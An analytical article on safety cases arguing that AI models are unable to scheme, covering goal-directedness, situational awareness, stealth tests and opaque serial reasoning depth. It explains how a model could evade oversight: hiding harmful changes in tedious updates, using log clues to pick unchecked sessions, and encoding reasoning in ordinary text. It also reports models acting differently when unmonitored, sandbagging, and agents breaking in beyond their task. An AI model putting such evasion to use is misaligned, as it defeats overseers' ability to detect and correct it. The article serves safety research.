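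Even if the measurements were perfect, few developers would want a model that stayed below the ceiling. Companies sell agents for their persistence, and a model that made little effort towards any goal would make little effort at its work. Developers want a model that pursues its assigned goals fully and pursues no others. But such a model has shown that it can pursue a goal, so the claim that it will not do the same for an unintended one is a claim that it is aligned, which concerns the probability that it will scheme if it can. Low goal-directedness could lower the estimate of that probability, provided that the tests covered acquired goals. A general ceiling might be realistic for a narrow system, such as one that only sorts messages into folders, but the safety case for that system would probably rest mostly on the limits on what it can do.

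## Situational awareness: what it includes and how much scheming needs

Situational awareness is a better basis for an inability argument than goal-directedness, because much of it is an ability. A model that does not know it has overseers cannot plan to deceive them, however hard it pursues its goals. The term covers several things, and a model can have some without the others, so a developer who claims that a model lacks situational awareness has to say which part is missing.

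### Knowing, using and seeking

Google DeepMind's account, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes it, has three components:

- knowledge of facts about language models and about the model's own deployment
- the ability to use those facts towards an aim
- the seeking of new facts of this kind.

A coding agent that wants to weaken a security check, for example, might know that it is an AI model, that the company can retrain it, and that engineers review some of its changes. It uses that knowledge when it reasons that a reviewer would reverse the change, and so hides it in a long, tedious update. It seeks new facts when it reads the project's settings to find out which updates go to a human reviewer.

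To deliberately deceive its overseers, a model must both know about its situation and act on that knowledge. A model that behaves well in training to have more freedom later must understand that its developer is training it, what the training rewards, and that its circumstances will change afterwards. Without that knowledge, it would not realise there is anyone to deceive, and any bad behaviour would be unconcealed, like an ordinary fault. Knowledge alone is not enough, since a chatbot can recite facts about its training without ever acting on them.

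Of the parts of situational awareness, scheming depends least on seeking out facts. A model may have learned in training how companies usually test and monitor their systems, but not whether anyone will read the log of this session. It has to find that out unless someone has already told it.

DeepMind's claim that situational awareness is necessary for scheming rests on two works. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) describes a model that develops unintended goals during training and deceives its overseers by reasoning about how they train and deploy it. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann call situational awareness a key enabler of that kind of deception. Barrett and colleagues accept that Cotra's scenario supports the claim that deliberate scheming needs some awareness.

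They also point out that Ngo and colleagues discuss failures that need no awareness. One is reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Another is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. These failures aren't scheming, so they don't refute the premise that scheming requires awareness, but they do count against DeepMind's top claim, which covers severe harm of any kind from a misaligned model.

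### Asking the model

The simplest way to measure situational awareness is to ask the model questions. The best-known set is the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in *Me, Myself, and AI* (2024). Its tasks test, among other things, whether a model knows facts about itself, recognises its own text, predicts its own behaviour, and can tell a test prompt from one a real user might send. Some require more than recall, because the model has to follow an instruction whose meaning depends on what the model is.

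Barrett and colleagues conclude from this work and an earlier study by Berglund and colleagues, *Taken out of context* (2023), that situational awareness is real and measurable and seems to grow with model size. Question sets test a model's knowledge well and its use of that knowledge to some extent. But they hardly test how well it seeks new facts, because a model answering questions has nowhere to look, and this is a serious gap for an inability argument.

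A low score on such a set would be good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge it needs to scheme. Large models today are unlikely to score low, because their training text contains a great deal about AI systems, how companies test them and how organisations work. The reviewers note that this general awareness may already be latent in a model before deployment. Developers therefore have to test what a model does with such knowledge.

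### DeepMind's eleven tasks

DeepMind's tests make the model an agent on a computer running Linux, with access to configuration files and in some cases to its own code. Barrett and colleagues count about three distinct tests among the eleven, because nine repeat one pattern. In those nine, the model has to realise that it cannot complete its task unless it changes a configuration file. In an invented example, an agent must write a long document while a setting caps the length of its output, so it has to notice the cap, find the file and raise the limit. Of the other two tests, one involves repairing a broken tool and the other getting information from logs.

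This makes a large difference to how much a failure can prove. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without the relevant awareness always fails, while an aware model fails each task half the time because it is clumsy with tools. If the eleven tasks were independent, an aware model would fail all of them about once in 2,000 attempts:

0.5¹¹ = 1/2,048

If there are really three tests, and tasks of the same kind succeed or fail together, it would fail everything one time in eight:

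0.5³ = 1/8

If a developer starts with even odds that the model is aware, the first calculation lowers the probability to about 0.05% and the second lowers it to about 11%. The model probably doesn't always pass or fail the nine similar tasks together, so the right answer is between the two. But 11% is far too high to support a claim that a model cannot do something.

Clumsiness like this makes failures on the tests hard to interpret. The reviewers think a model might understand its situation but still fail because it lacks persistence, skill with tools or the ability to solve small problems. A model as careless as Gemini 1.5 Pro was in Blocksworld could easily fail a configuration task for that reason. To separate awareness from these other abilities, a test could pair each task with a control version, identical except that the obstacle has nothing to do with the model itself. If the model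 could raise a limit on some other program but not on its own output, the failure would be stronger evidence that it lacks awareness.

An obedient model might also get a low score. It could notice the setting that limits it and leave the setting alone because nobody gave it permission to make changes. The reviewers say the tasks measure agency and cannot distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it but does not act on it. A developer could reduce this ambiguity by telling the model to remove any obstacle it finds, by training it to do so, or by examining its internal activations for signs that it recognised the limit. According to the reviewers, DeepMind did not examine the model's activations this way or use elicitation designed to bring out hidden abilities. Sandbagging could also produce a low score.

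### How the reviewers graded the evidence

Barrett and colleagues graded DeepMind's evidence by asking how much more likely the test results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They used five verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, and gave no numbers because they thought the necessary estimates were too subjective.

The researchers judge that the results moderately support the claim that current models do not reliably show the behaviours the tests measure. The results only weakly support the claim that the models lack the basic situational awareness that matters in deployment. This is because we would expect an unaware model to fail the tests, but a model whose awareness takes a form the tests do not cover, such as awareness that builds up over many sessions, would be only slightly less likely to fail.

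The safety case needs the claim with weak support, which is that the model does not understand its situation well enough to scheme. A reader could accept every test result as DeepMind reported it and still doubt this claim, because most of the uncertainty lies in inferring it from the fact that the model did not change the configuration file. More runs of the same tasks would strengthen only the claim that already has moderate support.

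A wider set of tests that examined each component of situational awareness separately would help more. Evaluators might tell the model how its overseers work and check whether its plans change, then withhold that information and check whether the model looks for it. The combined results would show which component was missing, which a single count of solved tasks cannot do.

### How much awareness is enough

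DeepMind claims that severe harm requires "basic" situational awareness, but it doesn't define "basic" precisely, and none of the works it cites sets a level. The reviewers read Cotra's report as supporting the need for some awareness, but not as determining the minimum or how to measure it. Laine et al. and Berglund et al. measure awareness but don't say how much would be dangerous. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), an earlier DeepMind paper, comes closest. It connects a model's knowledge of itself to actions it takes for a purpose, but it supports the claimed threshold only in part. The reviewers also object that DeepMind set the pass rate on its tests arbitrarily.

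They conclude that the literature supports the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. That claim is of little use to an inability argument, which must specify how much situational awareness scheming requires.

There may be no single level to find, because the awareness that scheming takes depends partly on the overseers. A simple calculation illustrates this. Let G be what a model gains, in terms of its hidden goal, if a covert act succeeds, and let C be what it loses if someone catches it. If p is the probability of getting caught, the act pays on average when:

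(1 − p) × G > p × C, which is the same as p < G / (G + C)

Suppose that getting caught is nine times as bad for the model as success is good. The act is then worthwhile only if the risk of getting caught is below 10%. Suppose also that a check always catches the model.

If staff check 5% of sessions, the act is worth the risk in an average session, so a model that knew only this rate could scheme without being able to tell one session from another. If staff check half of all sessions, the model has to find the ones they are unlikely to check, and a clue would be enough for that. For example, if a line about an upcoming review appears in the logs of 95% of the sessions that staff check and 5% of the others, a session without the line has only a 5% chance of being checked, and the act is worth the risk again.

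The level t in the inability argument is therefore lower when checks are rare, and lower still when the model can identify the checks from the logs. A value of t set in a laboratory could be too high for a deployment with less supervision. These numbers assume a model that calculates rationally. A real model might act on much worse information, and although it would be caught more often, it would still be scheming.

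### Awareness supplied by the deployment

In practice, a language model is one part of a larger system. Barrett and colleagues describe such a system as having eleven components, including the people who assign and review work and the software that assembles prompts, stores memories, runs tools and keeps logs. They say DeepMind's tests examined only the language model.

The other components can supply much of the information the model lacks. A system prompt may describe the company and its monitoring. An employee may give the agent internal security documents or a map of the network to help it with a task. An agent can also save what it discovers to logs or memory files, where later copies of the same model will read it. The reviewers describe a model that gathers information over many ordinary tasks, none of which reveals enough to set off a monitor. Most of DeepMind's tests last a single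 session, so they would miss this.

Access rights differ in that they can make knowledge unnecessary. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a safety researcher tests an agent in what should be an isolated environment, but the agent has a privileged account and an unrestricted internet connection, so it doesn't have to work out how to get past restrictions. It collects passwords and other valuable material, sends credentials to an outside location and sets up a foothold there. The reviewers list skill in cybersecurity and long-term planning as necessary for this, and situational awareness only as helpful.

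The scenario with the privileged account is a strong objection to DeepMind's broad claim that the model could not cause severe harm. It is a weaker objection to the premise that scheming requires awareness, because an agent that openly takes passwords is not deceiving anyone. Prompts and memory are a stronger objection to that premise, because they can give a model that fails the tests the knowledge it needs to scheme.

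A prompt that explains the monitoring gives the model knowledge it would otherwise have to look for, but the model still has to conclude that it should behave differently when the monitor is off. A developer could try to rest the inability argument on this remaining step.

That argument has already failed for Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, because it sometimes drew this conclusion when Apollo Research supplied the facts. A model that fails DeepMind's tasks because it does not look for configuration files may therefore lack only the component that a deployment can most easily make up for.

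### Testing the system or narrowing the claim

One reply is to test the whole deployed system, including its prompts, memory and tools. Barrett and colleagues recommend this, with tests that cover awareness that comes from prompts or accumulates over several sessions. The most demanding version would give the model everything a careless employee might tell it, including how the monitoring works, and then press it to use that information against its overseers. If the model still failed, the developer would have a much stronger argument, because a leaked document could not add much to what the model already had. But a capable model would probably succeed, and the developer would then lose the argument altogether.

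The reviewers' alternative is to narrow the claim to what the tests examined. A developer might say that a given model, with a given prompt and no memory between sessions, lacks the situational awareness that scheming requires. This claim is easier to support, but it stops applying once an engineer connects the model to the company's internal documents. That may be acceptable for an assistant with a fixed prompt and few tools, but a claim about an agent that works across a company's code would need revising whenever the agent's surroundings changed.

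A developer could also keep sensitive facts from the model by removing descriptions of the monitoring from prompts, blocking access to relevant logs and clearing its memory after each session. These precautions seem sensible, but an argument that depends on them is closer to a control argument. Its evidence should include a red team's attempts to get those facts to the model.

### The scores of Gemini models

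Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) gives results for the same eleven tasks. An agent running Gemini 3 Pro solved three of them. Google concluded that the model had not reached either of the two levels of "instrumental reasoning" that its framework then used for misalignment. It added that research on this way of testing was at an early stage, so it did not give the results explicit criteria for accepting risk.

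Gemini 3 Pro's score of three out of eleven is less reassuring than it sounds, because only two of the tasks fall outside the configuration pattern, so at least one of the three it solved must fit that pattern. At least once, then, the agent recognised that a configuration file was blocking its task and changed the file. The eight failures show that it did not do this reliably. Nobody has established how much awareness scheming needs, so it is unclear whether this is too little.

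Google was less confident about its next major model. The executive summary of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, says Google "cannot rule out" that the model, without mitigations, is approaching the company's capability level for stealth and situational awareness. Google describes that level as indicating a potential to undermine or evade human oversight. Because the level combines both capabilities, the statement does not show how much of the concern is about awareness.

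A model that is only approaching the level can still be an acceptable risk under Google's framework. But an inability argument requires the developer to be confident that the model is below the level, and Google would no longer say even that Gemini 4 Argon was well below it. In the same summary, Google reports that it has built a platform for monitoring agents and responding to their actions, and has carried out a broader risk assessment.

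Comparisons between models also have to allow for persistence. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Google announced Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, two weeks after making Argon widely available. Google said its teams had seen Carbon work for days and keep going after reaching dead ends. A model like that might solve more of the eleven tasks than Gemini 3 Pro even if it had no more situational awareness, because it would keep searching until it found the right file.

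## Stealth: comparing models with skilled humans

To scheme, a model that understands how people oversee it also needs stealth, the ability to act without them noticing. Google DeepMind's inability argument rests on these two abilities. Scheming is covert by definition, so a model that could hide nothing could not scheme for long. Stealth is therefore a promising precursor, but how much of it a model needs depends on who is overseeing it.

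### Stealth and the overseer

Stealth depends on the model, the overseer and the action. S(m, o, a) is the probability that model m completes covert action a before overseer o notices and stops it. Suppose a model slips an unwanted change into a software update. To use illustrative figures, a tired reviewer might miss it 40% of the time and a good automated monitor 2% of the time. S is then 20 times as high against the reviewer, although the model's skills are the same.

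A low score on a stealth test shows that the model could not get past the overseer in that test. A developer can apply the result to deployment only if the overseers there are at least as good. They may not stay that good, and if they get worse, the same model's stealth can rise. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues list several ways human oversight fails: people trust a machine because it is usually right, stop reading alerts after too many false alarms, and approve changes under time pressure. They add that AI systems may write some of the monitoring and logging code later used to oversee AI systems.

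A deployment can also make a model's actions harder to detect. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an agent reaches a privileged position through a series of file reads and settings changes that individually look harmless. No monitor flags any single step, so the agent needs little skill at concealment. Tests of the language model alone would miss this effect of the deployment.

### Why DeepMind chose top human level

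DeepMind turns this relation into a threshold by comparing models with employees under ordinary company oversight. Barrett and colleagues find three premises behind its conclusion that a model would need top human-level stealth:

- Ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled insiders from doing severe harm.
- Companies will oversee AI agents at least as closely as they oversee employees.
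- AI agents resemble people in the respects that matter for oversight.

Comparing models with skilled humans is useful because companies have long experience with dishonest employees and almost none with scheming models. It also gives testers a baseline, since people can attempt the same tasks as the model.

DeepMind describes its evidence for the first premise as threat modelling and examples. The reviewers found no formal threat model and no worked examples, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has worked in the past. They regard the premise as an intuitive analogy. They also found no practical description of "default oversight" that covers details such as who reviews the work, who can block an action, and how quickly someone can shut the system down. Without those details, nobody can check whether a model's oversight is comparable to an employee's.

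The first premise also risks becoming circular. If an employee sabotages a company, a defender of the premise can reply that this person must have been among the most skilled. To avoid this, DeepMind would need a measure of stealth that does not depend on whether the sabotage succeeded.

### Severe harm without concealment

Barrett and colleagues looked for cases where people caused great harm under ordinary oversight without exceptional stealth. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. One estimate put the losses at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

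Nobody was hiding anything in the CrowdStrike outage or the Knight Capital loss. In each case, a single accepted change did the damage because it reached running systems by a privileged route and the ordinary controls failed to stop it. DeepMind's diagram contains the claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the CrowdStrike outage refutes that claim as worded. Knight Capital is a weaker counterexample because its loss was below the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold for severe harm.

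The two accidents do not show that a schemer could cause a similar disaster. We know about them because they were disastrous, and companies install vast numbers of updates that do little or no harm. A schemer would need access to the right system and would have to find one of the rare changes that cause a disaster. But it could search for such a change deliberately, and a reviewer who saw only the change would have no more reason to reject it than if it had been made by mistake.

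The accidents therefore count more against the level of stealth DeepMind chose than against the claim that scheming requires stealth. For a single quick action, a model may only need to make a harmful change look like ordinary work. Knight Capital's losses built up within 45 minutes, so a saboteur in a similar position would have needed to stay hidden no longer than that. A long campaign, such as corrupting a research programme over many months while colleagues keep checking the results, more plausibly requires top human-level stealth.

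The reviewers also mention a closer parallel to scheming, at the French bank Société Générale. One of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, deliberately hid unauthorised positions from the bank's controls, and the bank lost about €4.9 billion when it closed them in January 2008. Whether this severe harm refutes DeepMind's premise depends on whether Kerviel was one of the most skilled insiders or an ordinary one who benefited from weak controls, and the premise gives no way to tell.

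### Speed, scale and volume

Even if ordinary oversight stopped nearly all human insiders, it might not work as well on AI agents. DeepMind acknowledges several of the reasons in its list of defeaters. An agent may act faster than people can respond. It may have more opportunities to do harm than an employee, and it may produce more code than anyone can review. It might also be so good at programming or hacking that reviewers cannot understand its work, in which case it would have little need to hide anything.

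A calculation shows how much the number of opportunities matters. Suppose that a human insider makes five attempts at sabotage, each with a 20% chance of getting past review. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 67%

Suppose that many copies of a model make 1,000 attempts between them. They would have the same overall chance of success as the human if each attempt had about a 0.11% chance of getting through. On these figures, the model could be about 180 times less likely than the human to conceal a single act and still have the same overall chance of success.

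This calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. But nearly all of the thousand attempts would fail, and if reviewers recognised even one as sabotage, the company might withdraw every copy of the model. Making many attempts helps a schemer only if the failures look like honest mistakes. They realistically could in programming, where reviewers find faults every day and usually just ask for a correction.

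Copies of a model can also fail in the same way at the same time because they share the same weights. Barrett and colleagues add that the layers of oversight may not be independent. Three checks that each miss 10% of harmful changes will together let through only 0.1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same changes.

The growth in output is already visible at Google. According to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads*, Google credits the model with raising code submissions by AI agents by more than 35%. Google also says its Chrome team used the model to separate core functions from a folder of about six million lines of older code, finishing months of work in weeks. Google reported that engineers undid nearly a third fewer changes, which suggests that the code was good, but that figure would not reflect a hidden flaw that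 had not yet caused trouble.

### What the stealth tests measure

DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with people on five stealth tests. Barrett and colleagues found that the tests differ greatly in how much they reveal about stealth.

| What the test measures | The reviewers' assessment |
|---|---|
| Covering up a subversive act and avoiding later detection | Informative, because it combines several steps of concealment |
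| Wording prohibited content so that an active monitor misses it | Informative, because it tests evasion directly |
| Breaking rules strategically during a long task | Limited, because a model could fail through poor planning or exploration |
| Using a pattern in the oversight | Weak as evidence about stealth in particular |
| Steering a person's decision unnoticed | Weak, because it measures persuasion more than stealth |

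On the last of these tests, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without detection. The reviewers count the results of the last two tests as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim that the model lacks the necessary stealth. The persuasion result matters for safety even if it is not a measure of stealth, because one of the three threats in DeepMind's argument is a model that sabotages human decisions. (The other two are the sabotage of code and of research.)

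The human scores are another weakness. DeepMind notes that they come from very few people and are noisy, which can distort the comparison in either direction. If testers recruit five people at random, there is only about a 23% chance that the group includes anyone from the most skilled 5% of the population. Raising that chance to 95% would take 59 people. A small group will therefore probably set a threshold below top human level, unless the testers deliberately recruit experts. This error is cautious, because a model that cannot match ordinary people cannot match the best people either.

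Noise can also set the bar too high, which is more dangerous for an inability argument. Suppose that each of the five people truly succeeds half the time and makes three attempts. There is about a 49% chance that at least one of them succeeds on all three. If that happened and the testers took the best person's score as the human level, the bar would be 100%. A model with a true success rate of 70% would appear to fall short, although it was better than everyone in the group.

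Barrett and colleagues conclude that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks robust top human-level stealth on these tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. A model might fail the tests and still be able to hide its actions in deployment, if deployment required a different kind of stealth or if tools and other software could do part of the hiding. DeepMind acknowledges that it is unclear whether the results apply to sabotaging code or research, because the settings are very different.

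### Google's joint capability level

Version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, introduced a single threshold that combines stealth with situational awareness, the "Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level". Google defines stealth as the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness as the ability to discover and use relevant details of the deployment. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without additional safeguards.

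Version 3.0, from September 2025, used almost the same wording for the first of its two exploratory levels, which Google called illustrative. The threshold's status and consequences have changed much more than its definition.

| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Instrumental Reasoning Levels 1 and 2 | One joint level for stealth and situational awareness |
| Status | Exploratory, with no rule for accepting risk | Part of the process for accepting risk |
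| Harm | Severe | Significant but not severe |
| Response | Possible monitoring of the chain of thought at Level 1; further research at Level 2 | Regular assessments of the remaining risk, with more safeguards if it is unacceptable |

Level 2 in the older version described a model that might undermine human control even while someone monitored its outputs, including its written reasoning. Version 3.1 has no equivalent, and its higher levels in this area concern how far a model can speed up or automate AI research. A model that can evade monitoring of its reasoning therefore falls under the same joint level as one that can evade only basic oversight, unless it also reaches one of the research levels.

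DeepMind's tests use top human level as their standard, while the joint level refers to basic oversight. The two standards match only if basic oversight stops everyone except the most skilled humans. If the reviewers are right to doubt that, a model could reach the joint level while scoring below the best people on the tests. The human-oversight premise therefore affects both how Google should interpret its test scores and whether the 2025 safety case works.

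The level also depends partly on what Google knows. Google defines the level by what Google cannot rule out, so better tests could show that a model is below it even if the model hasn't changed. This definition also puts the burden of proof on Google, as an inability argument requires.

### From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon

Google reported in November 2025 that an agent running Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges, though the same report describes the set as having five. The score doesn't show what kind of skill the model had, which matters because solving the challenge that tests covering up an act would be a bigger problem for an argument based on stealth than solving the one that tests persuasion.

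In October 2026, people publicly claimed that Gemini 4 Argon had beaten the human baseline on all four stealth tests. Anyone who wants to rely on that claim should check it against the section on the joint level, about four pages long, in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report's executive summary, as quoted by thezvi, says Argon may be approaching the joint level, but this neither confirms nor contradicts the claim.

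That statement is still a clear change from November 2025, when Google said that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached either of the earlier levels. An easier definition of Level 1 cannot explain the change, since the wording is nearly the same.

Even if the claim about the four tests is correct, the two models' results are not directly comparable, so they don't show a rise from one out of four to four out of four. Solving a challenge means meeting a fixed standard, while beating a human baseline means scoring higher than particular people did. On a test that people find very difficult, a model could beat the baseline and still fail most of its attempts.

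Google includes a separate assessment of Argon's alignment, in addition to its monitoring platform and broader risk assessment. Thezvi reports that the monitoring covers the model's actions and chain of thought, and that a dedicated response team receives the alerts.

### What a high score would mean for the argument

If a model beat the human baseline on all four tests, DeepMind would no longer have evidence that the model lacks stealth. The whole case would then rest on the model's lack of situational awareness, which prompts and memory can make up for.

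The result would not prove that the model could scheme successfully, because the tests are small, some of them measure other skills, and a real company might have better monitors. For the same reasons, a low score is only weak evidence of inability, and a developer cannot accept the tests when a model fails and dismiss them when it passes. The developer is the one making a claim, so uncertainty about what the tests show counts against the inability argument in either case.

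A developer might reply, perhaps correctly, that a few testers do not represent the most skilled humans, so a model that beats them could still be below the required level. To use this argument in a safety case, the developer would have to recruit people with proven skill at deceiving organisations and show that the model does worse than they do. The developer should also set the standard before seeing the model's score, because otherwise it could keep looking for better people whenever a model matched the last group.

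The developer could avoid the comparison with humans by measuring S for the overseers it actually uses. A red team would give the model covert tasks, encourage it to succeed, and record how often it got past the real monitors and reviewers. The result would apply to a particular deployment, and the developer could repeat the test whenever the oversight changed. But a low figure would show that the monitors work against this model, which is evidence for a control argument rather than an inability argument.

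## Opaque multi-step reasoning: scheming without readable thoughts

A model that hides its actions may still reveal its plans in its reasoning. Many models now write out a chain of thought before they act, and monitors can read it. If a model could not work out a plan without writing it down, its overseers would have a chance to stop the plan early. A developer might therefore base a safety case on the model's lack of opaque multi-step reasoning.

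### Visible, obfuscated and hidden reasoning

Balesni and colleagues distinguish three forms of scheming reasoning by how easily an overseer could detect them:

- Visible reasoning appears in the model's output, where a person or an automated monitor can easily recognise it. For example, the model might write that it intends to deceive its developer.
- Obfuscated reasoning also appears in the output, but in a disguised form that a reader could miss, perhaps because the words do not have their usual meaning.
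- Hidden reasoning does not appear in any output that overseers can see in that deployment. It may take place entirely in the model's activations, or in written notes that nobody monitors.

Whether reasoning is hidden therefore depends partly on the deployment, because even a readable chain of thought is hidden if the company using the model doesn't monitor it.

A model that is incapable of obfuscated and hidden reasoning can still scheme visibly. This inability supports only the narrower conclusion that the model cannot scheme without leaving readable evidence. To conclude that the model is safe, the developer also has to claim that someone will use the evidence (line 4 below):

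1. Scheming requires several dependent steps of reasoning.
2. This model cannot take that many steps without writing them in a readable form.
3. So if this model schemes, it leaves readable evidence.
4. Someone will read the evidence and act on it before the model does serious harm.
5. So this model's scheming will not cause serious harm.

Line 4 is a claim about safeguards, which makes this partly a control argument. Balesni and colleagues allow one exception. A model that can scheme only by reasoning in writing cannot scheme in a deployment that does not let it write any reasoning. An email filter that answers only "spam" or "not spam" might qualify, but a coding agent would not, because it writes at length as it works.

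The claim about monitoring can fail even when the claim about inability is true. Suppose a company monitors 90% of a model's sessions, the monitor detects 95% of the scheming in those sessions, and staff respond in time to 90% of its alerts. The company would stop about 77% of schemes (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9) and the other 23% would go ahead, even if the model wrote out every scheme in plain language.

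The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that having readable evidence is different from using it. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened. But the agents had acknowledged in writing that the break-in was outside their task, and this did not prevent it.

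OpenAI has since extended its monitoring and, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), now monitors all internal work in which its Astra models use tools. The system alerts people who can stop a job. OpenAI runs a similar monitor on customers' use of Astra with tools. More of the model's work is therefore watched, but this doesn't show what share of schemes the monitor would recognise.

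### Why long calculations pass through text

Line 2 draws its support from the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer writes one token at a time:

1. It turns the text so far into lists of numbers, one list for each token.
2. It passes the numbers through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the results of the layer below and can combine results from different tokens.
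3. At the top of the stack, it picks the next token and adds it to the text.
4. It starts again at the bottom with the longer text.

A layer's results can reach lower layers only through the token the model has just written. If a calculation has more dependent steps than the stack of layers can fit, some intermediate results must therefore pass through the text.

Suppose a model has to square a number, add 1, keep only the last two digits, and repeat. Starting from 7, the results are 50, 1, 2, 5, 26 and 77. Anyone following the rule needs the fifth result to calculate the sixth. If the model has 60 layers and each round takes five, it can do 12 rounds before it has to write something. To do 100 rounds, it would have to write at least eight intermediate results before giving the answer. An overseer might see only every twelfth result, so even a model that depends on writing does some of its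 reasoning silently.

Adding up 64 numbers is different, although it takes 63 additions. The model can add the numbers in pairs, all at the same time, then add those totals in pairs, and so on, finishing in six rounds. Transformers can do a vast amount of work in parallel like this, but they have limited capacity for long chains in which each step depends on the one before.

### A limit set by the architecture

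Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this idea into a measure called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of simple operations between one readable point in a computation and the next. A simple operation, such as addition or multiplication, takes at most two numbers.

They calculate the depth of a tiny network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four neurons each. The first hidden layer has a depth of 2, one for a multiplication and one for an activation function. The second has a depth of 4, because it also adds four numbers, which takes two rounds. The output layer needs a multiplication and two rounds of addition, for a depth of 3. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

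This method gives an upper bound on depth, since there may be a shallower way to compute the same result. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound rises from 4,490 at 1 billion parameters to 11,662 at 27 billion. The largest model therefore has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different definition and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

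depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers represent each token), and S is the length of the text in tokens. Both logarithms are rounded up. The table applies the formula to three imaginary models reading 131,072 tokens.

| | Layers | Width | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60 | 8,192 | 5,160 |
| Twice as wide | 60 | 16,384 | 5,400 |
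| Twice as many layers | 120 | 8,192 | 10,320 |

Doubling a model's number of layers doubles its depth, while doubling its width adds only about 5%. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models has grown little in recent years, and that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Developers have instead lengthened their models' calculations by having them write more.

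A developer can calculate depth from the design alone, before training begins, so the result does not depend on the model's effort or honesty. Tests of goal-directedness, situational awareness and stealth lack this advantage.

The calculation counts arithmetic operations, not inferences, so it does not show how much thinking fits into a given depth. If one inference took 1,000 sequential operations, the largest Gemma 3 model could make 11 inferences before writing a token. If it took 100, the model could make 116. An inability argument requires an estimate of how many sequential operations an inference takes, and neither group gives one.

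Complexity theory gives a rough indication that a model would struggle to do a lot of planning without writing it out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve certain problems, including a standard form of planning under uncertainty. But these results concern what happens as problems grow, so they do not rule out a short plan.

The figure also depends on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts many tokens at once and refines them in up to 48 steps. The model's depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if overseers can understand the intermediate drafts, and up to about 48 times if they cannot, although the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps.

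Sheffield and colleagues count written tokens as readable if the model originally learned to produce them from human material, even if later training makes the text hard to follow. This rule lets a developer calculate depth in advance. But a model's reasoning could become unreadable without any change in its depth, so they recommend using the measure to complement tests of monitoring, not replace them.

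### Where the limit is loose

A model can do more within a given depth than the chained calculation suggests, partly because it can work in parallel. If a plan consists of choosing the best of 50 options, a person might consider them one after another, but a model can assess all 50 at once. The plan looks long when written out, but few of its steps depend on earlier ones.

Shortcuts are another reason. In the calculation above, the result after 77 is 30, and the one after that is 1, which has already appeared, so the same six numbers repeat from then on. Anyone who notices this can work out that the 600th result is 77 without doing 600 rounds, and a model that had seen many such sequences in training might have learned the pattern. Training can also teach a model to fold several written steps into one silent one. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this leaves the depth unchanged, because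 the model uses its existing layers better.

Meaning hidden in ordinary text is a more serious problem because it would bypass the depth limit. If a model could write sentences with a second meaning that only it could recover, it could continue reasoning through the text for as long as it needed. The calculated depth would stay the same because the calculation treats the text as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that transformers can do this in theory and expect that training a model to do it would eventually work. A limit on depth is therefore evidence against hidden reasoning in the activations but not against obfuscated reasoning in text, which only tests can address.

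### What models can do without writing

A simple test for silent reasoning is to make a model answer immediately. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* does this with easy maths problems and reports the result in human time. A horizon of five minutes means that the model solves about half of the problems that take a person five minutes. The human times are Claude Opus 4.5's estimates of how long each problem would take the median participant in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The researcher would have preferred to time real people.

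The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in a similar way before its release in September 2026 and estimated about 30 minutes, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card. Silent ability had already been rising from one GPT model to the next, but this was far above the trend. *Astra is hard to monitor* gives 5 to 9 minutes as the range to expect from Astra's general capabilities. The institute cautioned that it had little time for testing and that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. OpenAI does not offer customers the mode without reasoning, so outside researchers cannot check the result.

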